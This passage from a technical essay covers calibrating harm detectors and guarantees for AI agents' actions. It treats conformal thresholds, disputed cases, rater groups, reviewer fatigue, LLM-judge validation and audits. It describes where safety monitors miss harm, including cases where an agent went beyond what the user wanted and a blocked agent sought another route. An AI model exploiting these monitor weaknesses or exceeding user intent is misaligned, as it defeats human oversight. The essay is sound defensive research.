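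The protected threshold made the check much less useful without making its confirmations more trustworthy. Nearly half of the confirmations were wrong under either threshold (25 of 54 and 7 of 15). The check made fewer errors on disputed videos because it confirmed far fewer videos of every kind.

### Why errors collect on disputed cases

Xiang and colleagues model each panel as three experts drawn at random from the pool of 20. If Q of the 20 would judge that a video shows the view, the number of favourable votes on a panel follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful taken from an urn. The table gives the results for three values of Q.

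| Experts of 20 who would pass the video (Q) | Chance that a panel of three passes it | If the panel rejects it, chance that the vote was 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 27% |
| 8 | 34% | 71% |
| 14 | 80% | 91% |

The main theorem follows because both chances rise with Q. Suppose a perfect recognizer can tell Q from the video and may wrongly confirm up to 10% of insufficient videos. To confirm as many sufficient videos as possible, it should start with the highest-Q videos, because they are the most likely to be labeled "sufficient". But when a panel rejects a high-Q video, the vote is usually two to one. So the rule that confirms the most sufficient videos at a fixed average error also wrongly confirms as many disputed videos as possible. The formal proof applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about optimal tests, once to "sufficient" and once to "disputed", and gets the same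 rule both times.

A second theorem covers imperfect recognizers: if one recognizer's score is a noisier version of another's, and both have the same average error rate, the more accurate one makes at least as many errors on disputed videos as the noisier one. A better recognizer makes fewer errors on undisputed videos, and calibration then loosens the threshold until the overall error rate is back at 10%. In the training data, 27% of insufficient videos were disputed. With that mix, cutting the error rate on undisputed videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed ones from 21% to 29%.

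The evidence for this second effect is weaker. Across 11 recognizers, accuracy and errors on disputed videos had a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, the less accurate of two recognizers wrongly confirmed 12 disputed videos, while the more accurate one wrongly confirmed 8. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when one model is a noisier version of the other, but real models rarely differ in only that way.

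Some of these errors may not be errors. If 14 of the 20 experts would pass a video, a panel still rejects it 20% of the time, even though a recognizer that confirms it agrees with most of the pool. Xiang and colleagues estimate that the pool's majority would also reject 56% of the disputed videos that standard calibration confirms for a recognizer about as accurate as theirs, compared with 23% for a perfect recognizer. They call the perfect recognizer "the least safe". That seems wrong to me in the most important sense of safety, though not in others.

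At least half of the experts would have passed most of the disputed videos that it confirms. But a fresh panel would still reject 39% of those videos. All these estimates depend on a fitted model, and three votes per video are too few to verify it.

The mathematics also relies on assumptions that the data only roughly meet. The challenge's organisers assigned raters automatically, but they don't describe the assignment as random. The guarantee requires the calibration videos and future ones to be drawn independently from the same distribution. But videos from one hospital resemble each other, and disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient ones in the training set and 16% in the test set. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no exact guarantee covers the system they tested.

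The study covered only surgical videos, so applying its result to agents' actions is an inference. That inference is reasonable if a fresh random panel labels each action, because nothing in the proof is specific to surgery. If the same three employees label everything, the theorem also depends on the assumption that they differ in strictness but agree about which actions are worse, which is doubtful when their values differ.

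For an agent, the protected cases would be actions that a panel calls harmful by two votes to one. A limit on errors in these cases would not cover deleting the file, because only one rater objected and the majority label is "harmless".

### One threshold that passes every test

The protected threshold comes from a general method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The hypothesis for each threshold is that its error rate exceeds the limit, and the developer may use the threshold only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. With several protected groups of cases, the procedure is:

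1. List the possible thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive.
2. At each threshold, count the errors in every group. For a group with n cases and k errors, calculate the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the group's p-value.
3. Take the largest p-value of all the groups.
4. If it is at most δ, accept the threshold and try the next one. Otherwise stop and keep the last threshold accepted.

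With probability at least 1 − δ, every group's true error rate is then within the limit. With 135 disputed videos and both α and δ set to 10%, the detector may wrongly confirm at most 8 of them (about 6%), compared with 12 if the limit only had to hold on average.

Xiang and colleagues set limits for all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, six groups defined by country or equipment vendor, and confirmations that came too early. The limit for disputed videos determined the threshold. The table compares this method with simpler ones on the training videos, using separate videos to calibrate and to evaluate.

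| Limit of 10% | Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | Sufficient videos confirmed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, on average | 20.7% | 33.2% |
| Overall, with 90% confidence | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| For every group, on average | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| For every group, with 90% confidence | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Requiring more confidence in the overall limit hardly helped, so the problem comes from averaging over all the videos. Counting each error on a disputed video 5 or 11 times still left an error rate of 16–19% on those videos. Setting an average limit for each group removed most of the excess error and kept more of the timely confirmations. But when Xiang and colleagues simulated repeated calibrations, that method exceeded at least one group's limit 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the strictest method. A developer who calibrates once and then relies on the result has reason to accept fewer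 timely confirmations in exchange for the extra confidence.

A detector can't reliably tell which cases a panel would dispute, so it is hard to apply a stricter threshold to those cases alone, even though doing so would reduce performance less. Xiang and colleagues tried raising the threshold wherever a model predicted disagreement, and the check confirmed fewer sufficient videos than with a single protected threshold. The cyberbullying study *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* reports the same difficulty. Its models made 1.9 times as many errors on contested comments as on clear ones, partly because the majority label is unstable when raters split. Yet a model's uncertainty ranked a contested comment above a clear one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One threshold for all cases avoids the problem, because the developer needs to know which cases are disputed only in the calibration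 set.

Learn then Test also works for error rates that can fall as the threshold loosens, such as the share of executed actions that are harmful. But sometimes no threshold passes. When Xiang and colleagues tried to limit the share of confirmations that were wrong, every threshold failed, even with a limit of 30%.

### The smallest group a threshold can protect

A group's p-value is lowest when its calibration cases contain no errors. If the true error rate were α, the chance of no errors in n cases would be (1 − α)^n. The group can therefore pass the test only if

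(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The table gives the smallest workable group sizes for δ = 0.1 and for a limit that holds only on average, which requires n + 1 to be at least 1/α.

| Limit α | Cases needed for 90% confidence | Cases needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 9 |
| 5% | 45 | 19 |
| 1% | 230 | 99 |

If any protected group has fewer cases than the minimum, the detector has to stop everything. For average limits, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) show in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that any fixed rule must choose the most cautious threshold for such a group if the rule uses only the group's own cases, ignores their order and holds for every exchangeable distribution. A developer can still merge groups, bring in other information or accept a looser limit.

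These minimums allow no errors. A threshold with a true error rate of 5%, half the limit, has only a 32% chance of making no errors in 22 cases, so a group of that size will usually need a much stricter threshold than the limit requires.

Disputed cases also take many ratings to find. In the worked population, panels of three would call 4.3% of all actions harmful by two votes to one. To collect 230 such cases, a developer would need panels to label about 5,300 actions, which takes about 16,000 ratings.

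### Rare fields in a tool call

Averages can hide errors in any rare category. When an agent uses a tool, it fills in several fields, such as the account, amount and message of a payment. An error in the message is usually less serious than an error in the account. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, group fields by their role and show what a limit on the average field allows. In their data, fields that identify the target of an action, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields. If every error falls on a target field, an overall limit of 1% allows an error rate in that role of

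1% / 0.12 ≈ 8%.

By the same arithmetic, a fifth of a rater pool could have a missed-harm rate five times the limit. If the developer controlled only the overall rate, they would have to lower its limit to 0.12% to keep the target role's rate under 1%.

Rahman and colleagues instead give each role its own threshold. This is possible because a field's role, unlike a future panel's vote, is known when the action arrives. The detector can then apply a stricter threshold to accounts than to message text. Each added threshold is another chance to be wrong, so a developer who wants 90% confidence in all of them at once has to divide the 10% risk of failure between the roles.

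Each role also needs enough calibration cases. The target role had between 145 and 531 fields for each of six models, enough for a 1% limit on average. Credentials, such as passwords, had at most 22 per model, so Rahman and colleagues merged them with other dangerous roles. The 1% limit covers the merged group, so the rate for credentials alone could be higher. Even the 91 credential fields from all the models would support a limit of only about 3% with 95% confidence.

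The separate thresholds blocked a lot of useful work. When every flagged call was rejected, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks under the separate thresholds and 27.4% under a single overall limit. Separating the roles probably accounts for only part of this drop, because the limits for the most dangerous roles were also lower, at 1% or 2%, than the overall limit of 10%.

An action can be of more than one kind, such as a deletion that also affects a shared folder. Five overlapping kinds have up to 32 combinations, many of them too rare to calibrate. Aldirawi and Guo calibrate each overlapping group separately and combine the results cautiously. For a harm detector, this means stopping an action if the threshold for any of its kinds would stop it. Every limit on missed harms still holds, because stopping more actions can't add missed harms, but the detector may stop more than necessary. *Region-aware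 error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) combines warnings on medical images in the same way, with limits that hold for each group on average.

### Limits for groups of raters

Protecting a kind of action doesn't protect a group of people who judge actions differently. For that, the developer has to compute the loss from the group's own labels. For group g and action i, the loss is

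L_i^g(τ) = the share of group g's raters who called action i harmful if s_i ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The developer runs conformal risk control once for each group and uses the strictest of the resulting thresholds. Every group's limit then holds on average, because a stricter threshold can't raise any group's missed-harm rate. To make a limit hold with high confidence, the developer can have one randomly chosen member of each group rate each action and apply Learn then Test to those labels.

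The divided pool from the worked example shows the effect. Its rater share on disputed actions is 0.8 in the smaller, more concerned group, 0.3 in the larger one and 0.4 overall. As before, the clearly harmful actions that get through add 0.5% to every group's missed-harm rate. If x is the share of disputed actions it lets through, a 1% limit requires

- for a random rater from the whole pool, 0.5% + 15% × 0.4 × x ≤ 1%, so x is at most 8% and the detector escalates about 92% of disputed actions;
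- for the more concerned group, 0.5% + 15% × 0.8 × x ≤ 1%, so x is at most 4% and the detector escalates about 96%.

If the detector caught every clearly harmful action, the shares would be 83% and 92%. If only the pool's limit applied, the concerned group's missed-harm rate would be 1.5%. Lowering that rate to 1% raises the share of all actions the detector stops from 18.3% to 18.9%.

The extra protection adds few escalations here because a 1% limit already stops nearly all disputed actions. With a 5% limit, it would raise the share of disputed actions escalated from 25% to 62.5%. A developer with a loose limit therefore has to accept a larger increase in escalations to protect a group, but the group also benefits more, since its missed-harm rate would otherwise be 9.5%.

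Few datasets have the labels this requires. *ModelCitizens* (2025) comes close, with US raters sorted by demographics into in-groups and out-groups. The minimum group sizes apply to the number of actions each group has rated. Ideally, a different member of the group would rate each action, so that the limit doesn't describe only a few people.

Two groups can be equally strict overall and object to different things, so comparing how often they object doesn't show which of them need a limit. In an irony dataset that *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* also used, men called 32% of items ironic and women 30%, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26% of items. Some of those disagreements could be due to chance.

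A limit for a group still averages over kinds of action, so the harms missed in that group could all be deletions. Setting a 1% limit with 90% confidence for every combination of group and kind of action would require at least 230 labelled cases per combination. Each added limit also makes it harder to find a threshold that passes every test. If a threshold has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten when there are ten tests.

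### What escalation costs

The thresholds in this example stop almost a fifth of all actions. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and every stopped action goes to one person, that person gets about 38 requests a day. People who get many requests may stop reading them carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

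Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. During each session, the agent asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

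The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to support a product decision. But if reviewers were this inattentive, they would approve 86% of the clearly harmful actions escalated to them in the worked example. Those actions make up 4.5% of all actions, so reviewers would let through 3.9% of all actions as clearly harmful ones, almost four times the limit.

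More escalation can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. On 125 difficult coding actions, escalating 64% of them let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating all of them let through 57%. Turan assumed this rate of fatigue and didn't measure it in people, so the result shows that escalating only some actions can be safest, but not what share to escalate.

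A developer can reduce the number of actions people have to review by blocking clearly harmful ones outright and escalating only the disputed ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that escalates even less often. When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

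Asking less often can let more harmful actions through. On real traffic, a fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of harmful actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. People could easily disagree about such cases, as they do about the deleted file, so these misses may be another example of errors being concentrated in disputed cases.

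### The reviewer is one more rater

The limits above count every escalated action as safe, but the reviewer may approve it. In the worked example, a reviewer drawn at random from the whole pool would approve 60% of disputed actions, and a second random rater would call 40% of those harmful. With 92% of disputed actions escalated, these approvals add 13.75% × 0.6 × 0.4 = 3.3% to the missed-harm rate, bringing it to 4.3% even if the reviewer refuses every clearly harmful action.

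The result for the concerned group depends heavily on who reviews. The table assumes that the detector meets the group's 1% limit and that people within a group judge independently.

| Who decides the escalated actions | Missed-harm rate for the concerned group |
|---|---|
| Someone from the larger group | 9.1% |
| Another member of the concerned group | 3.3% |
| The affected person | 1.0% |

If disputed actions weren't escalated, the rate would be 12.5%. A reviewer from the larger group therefore undoes most of the protection that the stricter threshold provides. Letting the affected person decide adds no missed harm, because an action they knowingly approve isn't harmful by their standard. For example, an agent that needs to delete a file from a shared folder should ask the file's owner, who may not be the person who assigned the task.

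The reviewer also needs more choices than yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that let a person change a proposed action before it runs. The owner of the disputed file could tell the agent to move it to the Trash, which would tidy the folder without losing the file.

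## Checking the calibration in use and stating the guarantee

LLM judges supply many of the labels that developers use to calibrate and test detectors, including those for the medical summaries and image descriptions in the studies above. To validate a judge, developers usually have people label a sample of the same items and measure how often the judge's labels match theirs. When items have more than one defensible label, this check can lead developers to choose the wrong judge.

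### Validating a judge when two labels are reasonable

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choice, where the rater picks one label, with response-set rating, where the rater ticks every label that could reasonably apply.

Suppose 100 people rate the deleted file. Sixty think only "harmless" is reasonable, ten think only "harmful" is, and thirty would accept either. If everyone has to choose one label and those thirty split evenly, 25 people answer "harmful". If they can tick both labels, 40 tick "harmful". A developer then puts the same two questions to two LLM judges many times.

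| | Answers "harmful" when forced to choose | Ticks "harmful" as a reasonable label |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 40% |
| Judge A | 40% | 40% |
| Judge B | 25% | 25% |

Judge A accepts the same labels as people do, but always picks "harmful" when it accepts both. Judge B never accepts both. When each must pick one label, judge B appears to match people perfectly and judge A appears to be 15 points off. But if the developer wants to stop any action that at least 30% of people could reasonably call harmful, only judge A gives the right answer for this file.

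Forced answers alone aren't enough to detect the problem, because many different response sets produce the same 25%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the forced answers determine the response sets only if the task instructions specify what raters should do when several labels are reasonable. A "maybe" option reserved for those cases would meet this condition.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual accuracy. For each common measure of agreement, they checked how well its top-ranked judge did on a practical job, such as deciding which outputs to suppress. In the published version, which used nine commercial models, they report that judges selected by forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral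 Small seventh on a toxicity task. Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

These worst-case figures depend on an assumption about the raters. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets by assuming that a fraction β of the raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, 15 of the 75 people who answered "harmless" would have accepted "harmful", so β is 20%. Guerdan and colleagues varied β over the range they had measured for the LLM judges, which ran from 10% to 53% on one task. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of answers, did almost as well as response sets until β reached 20–30%. Whether the problem is serious therefore depends on the raters'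 β. Developers can estimate it by asking for both kinds of answer on a small sample, and in these experiments 100 to 200 paired ratings were enough.

Response sets also use a different standard of harm. They record whether a harmful reading is reasonable, much like the strict rule for ambiguous agent records described earlier. If a guarantee is about the answer a random rater would give when forced to choose, the judge should reproduce forced answers. The developer has to decide which standard the guarantee uses before validating the judge.

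### How much safety judges differ from each other

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) studied whether giving a language model documents to consult makes its answers less safe. The study put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models, with and without Wikipedia articles, and used three guard models to label every answer. The table shows the share of answers that each guard model labeled unsafe.

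| Type of harm | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

The overall rates are fairly close, but ShieldGemma flagged almost no financial crime or fraud, which mostly falls outside its policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material.

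Kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Given how often each judge flagged answers, this means each pair disagreed on roughly 10–16% of answers. Even for the pair that agreed most, a detector that matched LlamaGuard's labels perfectly would have a missed-harm rate of about 7.5% by WildGuard's standard. Nobody compared the harm labels with human ones, so the results don't show which judge agrees most with people.

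Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges also give inconsistent scores across repeated runs. Some judges can label a response ambiguous instead of harmful or safe. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) collected more than 700,000 judged responses from 26 small language models, using a scale that scores ambiguous responses halfway between harmful and safe. Ambiguous labels dominated, and the ranking of the models changed substantially depending on how the researchers scored the responses. Many of the ambiguous responses were off-topic or unintelligible, so the label didn't necessarily mean that people would disagree about whether they were harmful.

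How ambiguous labels are counted can decide whether a detector meets its limit. Suppose 0.5% of all proposals are let through by the detector and labeled harmful by a judge, and another 2% are let through and labeled ambiguous. The missed-harm rate is 0.5% if ambiguous counts as harmless, 1.5% if it counts as half a harm, and 2.5% if it counts as harmful. For an LLM judge, the standard of harm therefore includes the rule for ambiguous answers, as well as the model version, the prompt and the number of runs.

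### What a human-rated sample adds

A threshold calibrated on a judge's labels limits missed harm by that judge's standard. The limit may not hold by a person's standard, even if the person and the judge agree on most actions. If they agree on 97% of actions, the other 3% could all be actions that the detector lets through and only the person calls harmful. A missed-harm rate of 1% by the judge's labels could then be 4% by the person's.

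Human ratings of a random sample of the actions let through measure the rate directly. If people call 7 of 500 such actions harmful, the estimate is 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.9%. When the judge has also labelled thousands of other actions, the developer can combine the two sources:

human rate ≈ judge's rate on all actions + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the sample).

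How much the judge's labels help depends on how well it identifies the few harmful actions. If it flagged six of the seven harmful actions in the sample and nothing else, the standard error falls from about 0.5 percentage points to about 0.2. If it flagged one of the seven and one other action, the standard error stays at about 0.5, so the judge's thousands of extra labels barely help, even though it agreed with people on over 98% of the sample in both cases.

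The sample estimates the human rate at the existing threshold but doesn't guarantee it. To get a guarantee, the developer has to calibrate on human labels. The estimate also applies only to the pool the raters came from.

### How well calibrated current detectors are

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public safety benchmarks. Each model decided whether to flag each item, and Hu compared the models' confidence with how often they were right. The table shows four of the general-purpose models.

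| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 |

OLMo had the best calibration of the four but missed over half of the harmful items. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of their decisions. These models are small and about two years old. A newer reference model, GPT-5.4 mini, flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones.

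The guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average. Their calibration error averaged 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. If 5% of an agent's proposals were harmful, and as hard to recognise as those items, the missed harmful proposals would make up 1.7% of all proposals with Llama Guard 3 and 2.5% with ShieldGemma.

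A different design gives better-calibrated scores. Most guard models read a text and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first under the label "safe" and then under "unsafe". Its score is the difference between the two results. On held-out benchmarks, its average calibration error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, and it made fewer mistakes with over 90% confidence than the other leading guard models. Its F1 score was almost the same as WildGuard's (84.9 and 84.8 out of 100), so the improvement is mainly in calibration.

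Both studies compared scores with one label per item, which gives little evidence about whether the scores match the share of raters who see harm. Hu also left out ToxiGen statements in the middle of a five-point toxicity scale, which are probably the ones people dispute most. Lek and colleagues took part of their training data from WildGuardMix, the dataset in which students changed 27.5% of the labels on hard prompts. Some of the "confident mistakes" in such tests may be items on which many raters would agree with the detector.

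The scores also depend on how common harm is. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and LLaDA-Guard's conversion from score to probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. On such a mix, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only 5% of an agent's actions are harmful and nothing else changes, the odds become

9 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47,

which is a probability of 32%. A developer who applies the cost rule with benchmark-calibrated scores would therefore block far too much. Recalibrating on the agent's own logs fixes this. A conformal threshold chosen on those logs doesn't have the problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

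### What can end a guarantee

A guarantee covers new actions and new ratings that resemble the calibration data, so a change in either can end it.

| Change | How it shows up | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the detector | Scores on the old calibration set move | Rescore the old examples and choose a new threshold |
| Different mix of familiar actions | The share of each kind of action moves | Reweight the old examples and choose a new threshold |
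| New kinds of action | Logs contain tools or apps that the calibration set lacks | Label examples of the new kinds |
| Different raters or a different LLM judge | Old and new raters label the same actions differently | Collect new labels |
| Changed policy | The developer knows the date | Relabel the calibration set |
| Changed opinions | Fresh raters from the same pool label old actions differently | Collect new labels |

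A new threshold is enough for the first two changes because the old labels are still right, but the new detector must not have been trained on the calibration examples. When the rater pool changes, the developer can sometimes get the new labels by reweighting the stored ratings. This works if the developer knows which group each rater belongs to and the new pool has the same groups in different proportions.

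Changes in people's judgments are harder to notice than changes in actions. If users become less tolerant of deletions, the detector's scores and the share of actions it stops stay the same. To detect this, a developer can keep a fixed set of old actions and have new raters from the pool rate them every few months. The set has to be fairly large, because with 200 disputed actions and one rating each, a rise in the average rater share from 40% to 50% is only about two standard errors.

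The detector can change what the agent does, because a blocked agent may try another way, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Logs recorded before the detector was switched on contain no such second attempts, and the ones that get through may be harmful in ways the detector scores inaccurately. The developer should therefore take the calibration set from logs recorded with the detector active, and check the calibration again after moving the threshold.

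Sometimes a detector needs retraining because new labels and a new threshold are not enough. ShieldGemma missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, one of Hu's benchmarks, because its policy covers only four types of harm. A developer who adopts a broader policy can relabel the calibration set and lower the threshold, but if the detector ranks the newly prohibited actions no higher than harmless ones, a threshold low enough to catch most of them will also stop many harmless actions.

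### Auditing the actions that went through

An audit checks the detector without relying on the original calibration. The developer draws 300 actions at random from those the detector let through, and people label them under the standard named in the guarantee. Suppose they find no harmful action. If the true rate among such actions were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

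p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%,

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the actions let through are harmful by that standard. A shortcut for any clean audit is to divide 3 by the sample size.

The result applies only to the standard used to label the actions. If one randomly chosen rater labelled each action, the result bounds how often a random rater would object, but not how often at least one of five people would. A limit for a particular group of raters needs a separate sample from that group. If a fifth of the ratings came from the more concerned group, the audit contains only 60 of that group's ratings, and even with no objections among them the bound is 4.9%. Auditors should also see only what the calibration raters saw, and not how each action turned out.

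Many good detectors will fail this audit. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 has no harmful labels only 22% of the time. One harmful label raises the bound to about 1.6%, and a developer who wants to allow for one and still show a bound of 1% needs to sample 473 actions. The developer should fix the sample size in advance and not repeat the audit until it passes, because each repeat gives the detector another chance to pass by luck. At a true rate of 1%, each audit has about a 5% chance of finding no harmful labels, so the chance that at least one of twelve monthly audits finds none is about 45%.

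The audit's rate is also a share of only the proposals the detector lets through, while the missed-harm rate is a share of all proposals. In the worked population, with a threshold that meets a 1% limit for a random rater, the detector lets through about 82% of proposals, so the rate of missed harm among those is 1% / 0.82, or 1.2%. An audit of 300 would typically find three or four harmful labels. With four, the upper bound is about 3%, even though the detector meets its 1% limit exactly.

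### A model statement of a guarantee

The table gives a complete statement for that detector, with invented dates and sources. The last column shows what a reader couldn't learn from the claim "under 1% harmful actions, checked by people". The rates are exact because the population is invented. A real statement would give counts and confidence intervals for its measured rates.

| Item | Full statement | What the vague claim leaves out |
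|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Actions the agent proposes in ordinary use, sampled from November 2026 logs with the detector active | Whether the actions came from real work or a benchmark |
| Denominator | All proposed actions | The rate is 1.2% of the actions let through |
| Raters | One person per action, drawn at random from a pool that matches the users | Whether "people" means users or three employees |
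| Standard of harm | The rater's own view, given only what the detector could see | The rate is 0.5% by the majority of the pool and 1.7% if any of five raters objects |
| Limit | At most 1% are harmful and let through automatically | The rate is 4.3% if random members of the pool decide the escalated actions |
| Average or high probability | On average over calibration sets of 999 actions | One calibration set can easily give a true rate of 0.5% or 1.6% |
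| Disputed cases | 3.3% of disputed actions are let through and harmful to a random rater | That the rate is over three times the limit |
| Groups | 1.5% for the more concerned fifth of the pool, 0.9% for the rest | That one group is above the limit |
| Date | Calibrated on 1 December 2026, and valid until the agent, detector, policy or user base changes, or until 1 June 2027 at the latest | Whether the claim still applies |

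In the worked population, the detector catches about 91% of harmful actions, so it would be false to say that it "catches 99% of harmful actions", as some developers might prefer. A random rater would call 11% of all proposals harmful. The harmful proposals that the detector lets through make up 1% of all proposals, so it catches 10 of every 11 harmful ones.

A developer with room for only one sentence could write: "On average, at most 1% of the actions this agent proposes are let through automatically and would be called harmful by a randomly chosen user (calibrated December 2026)."
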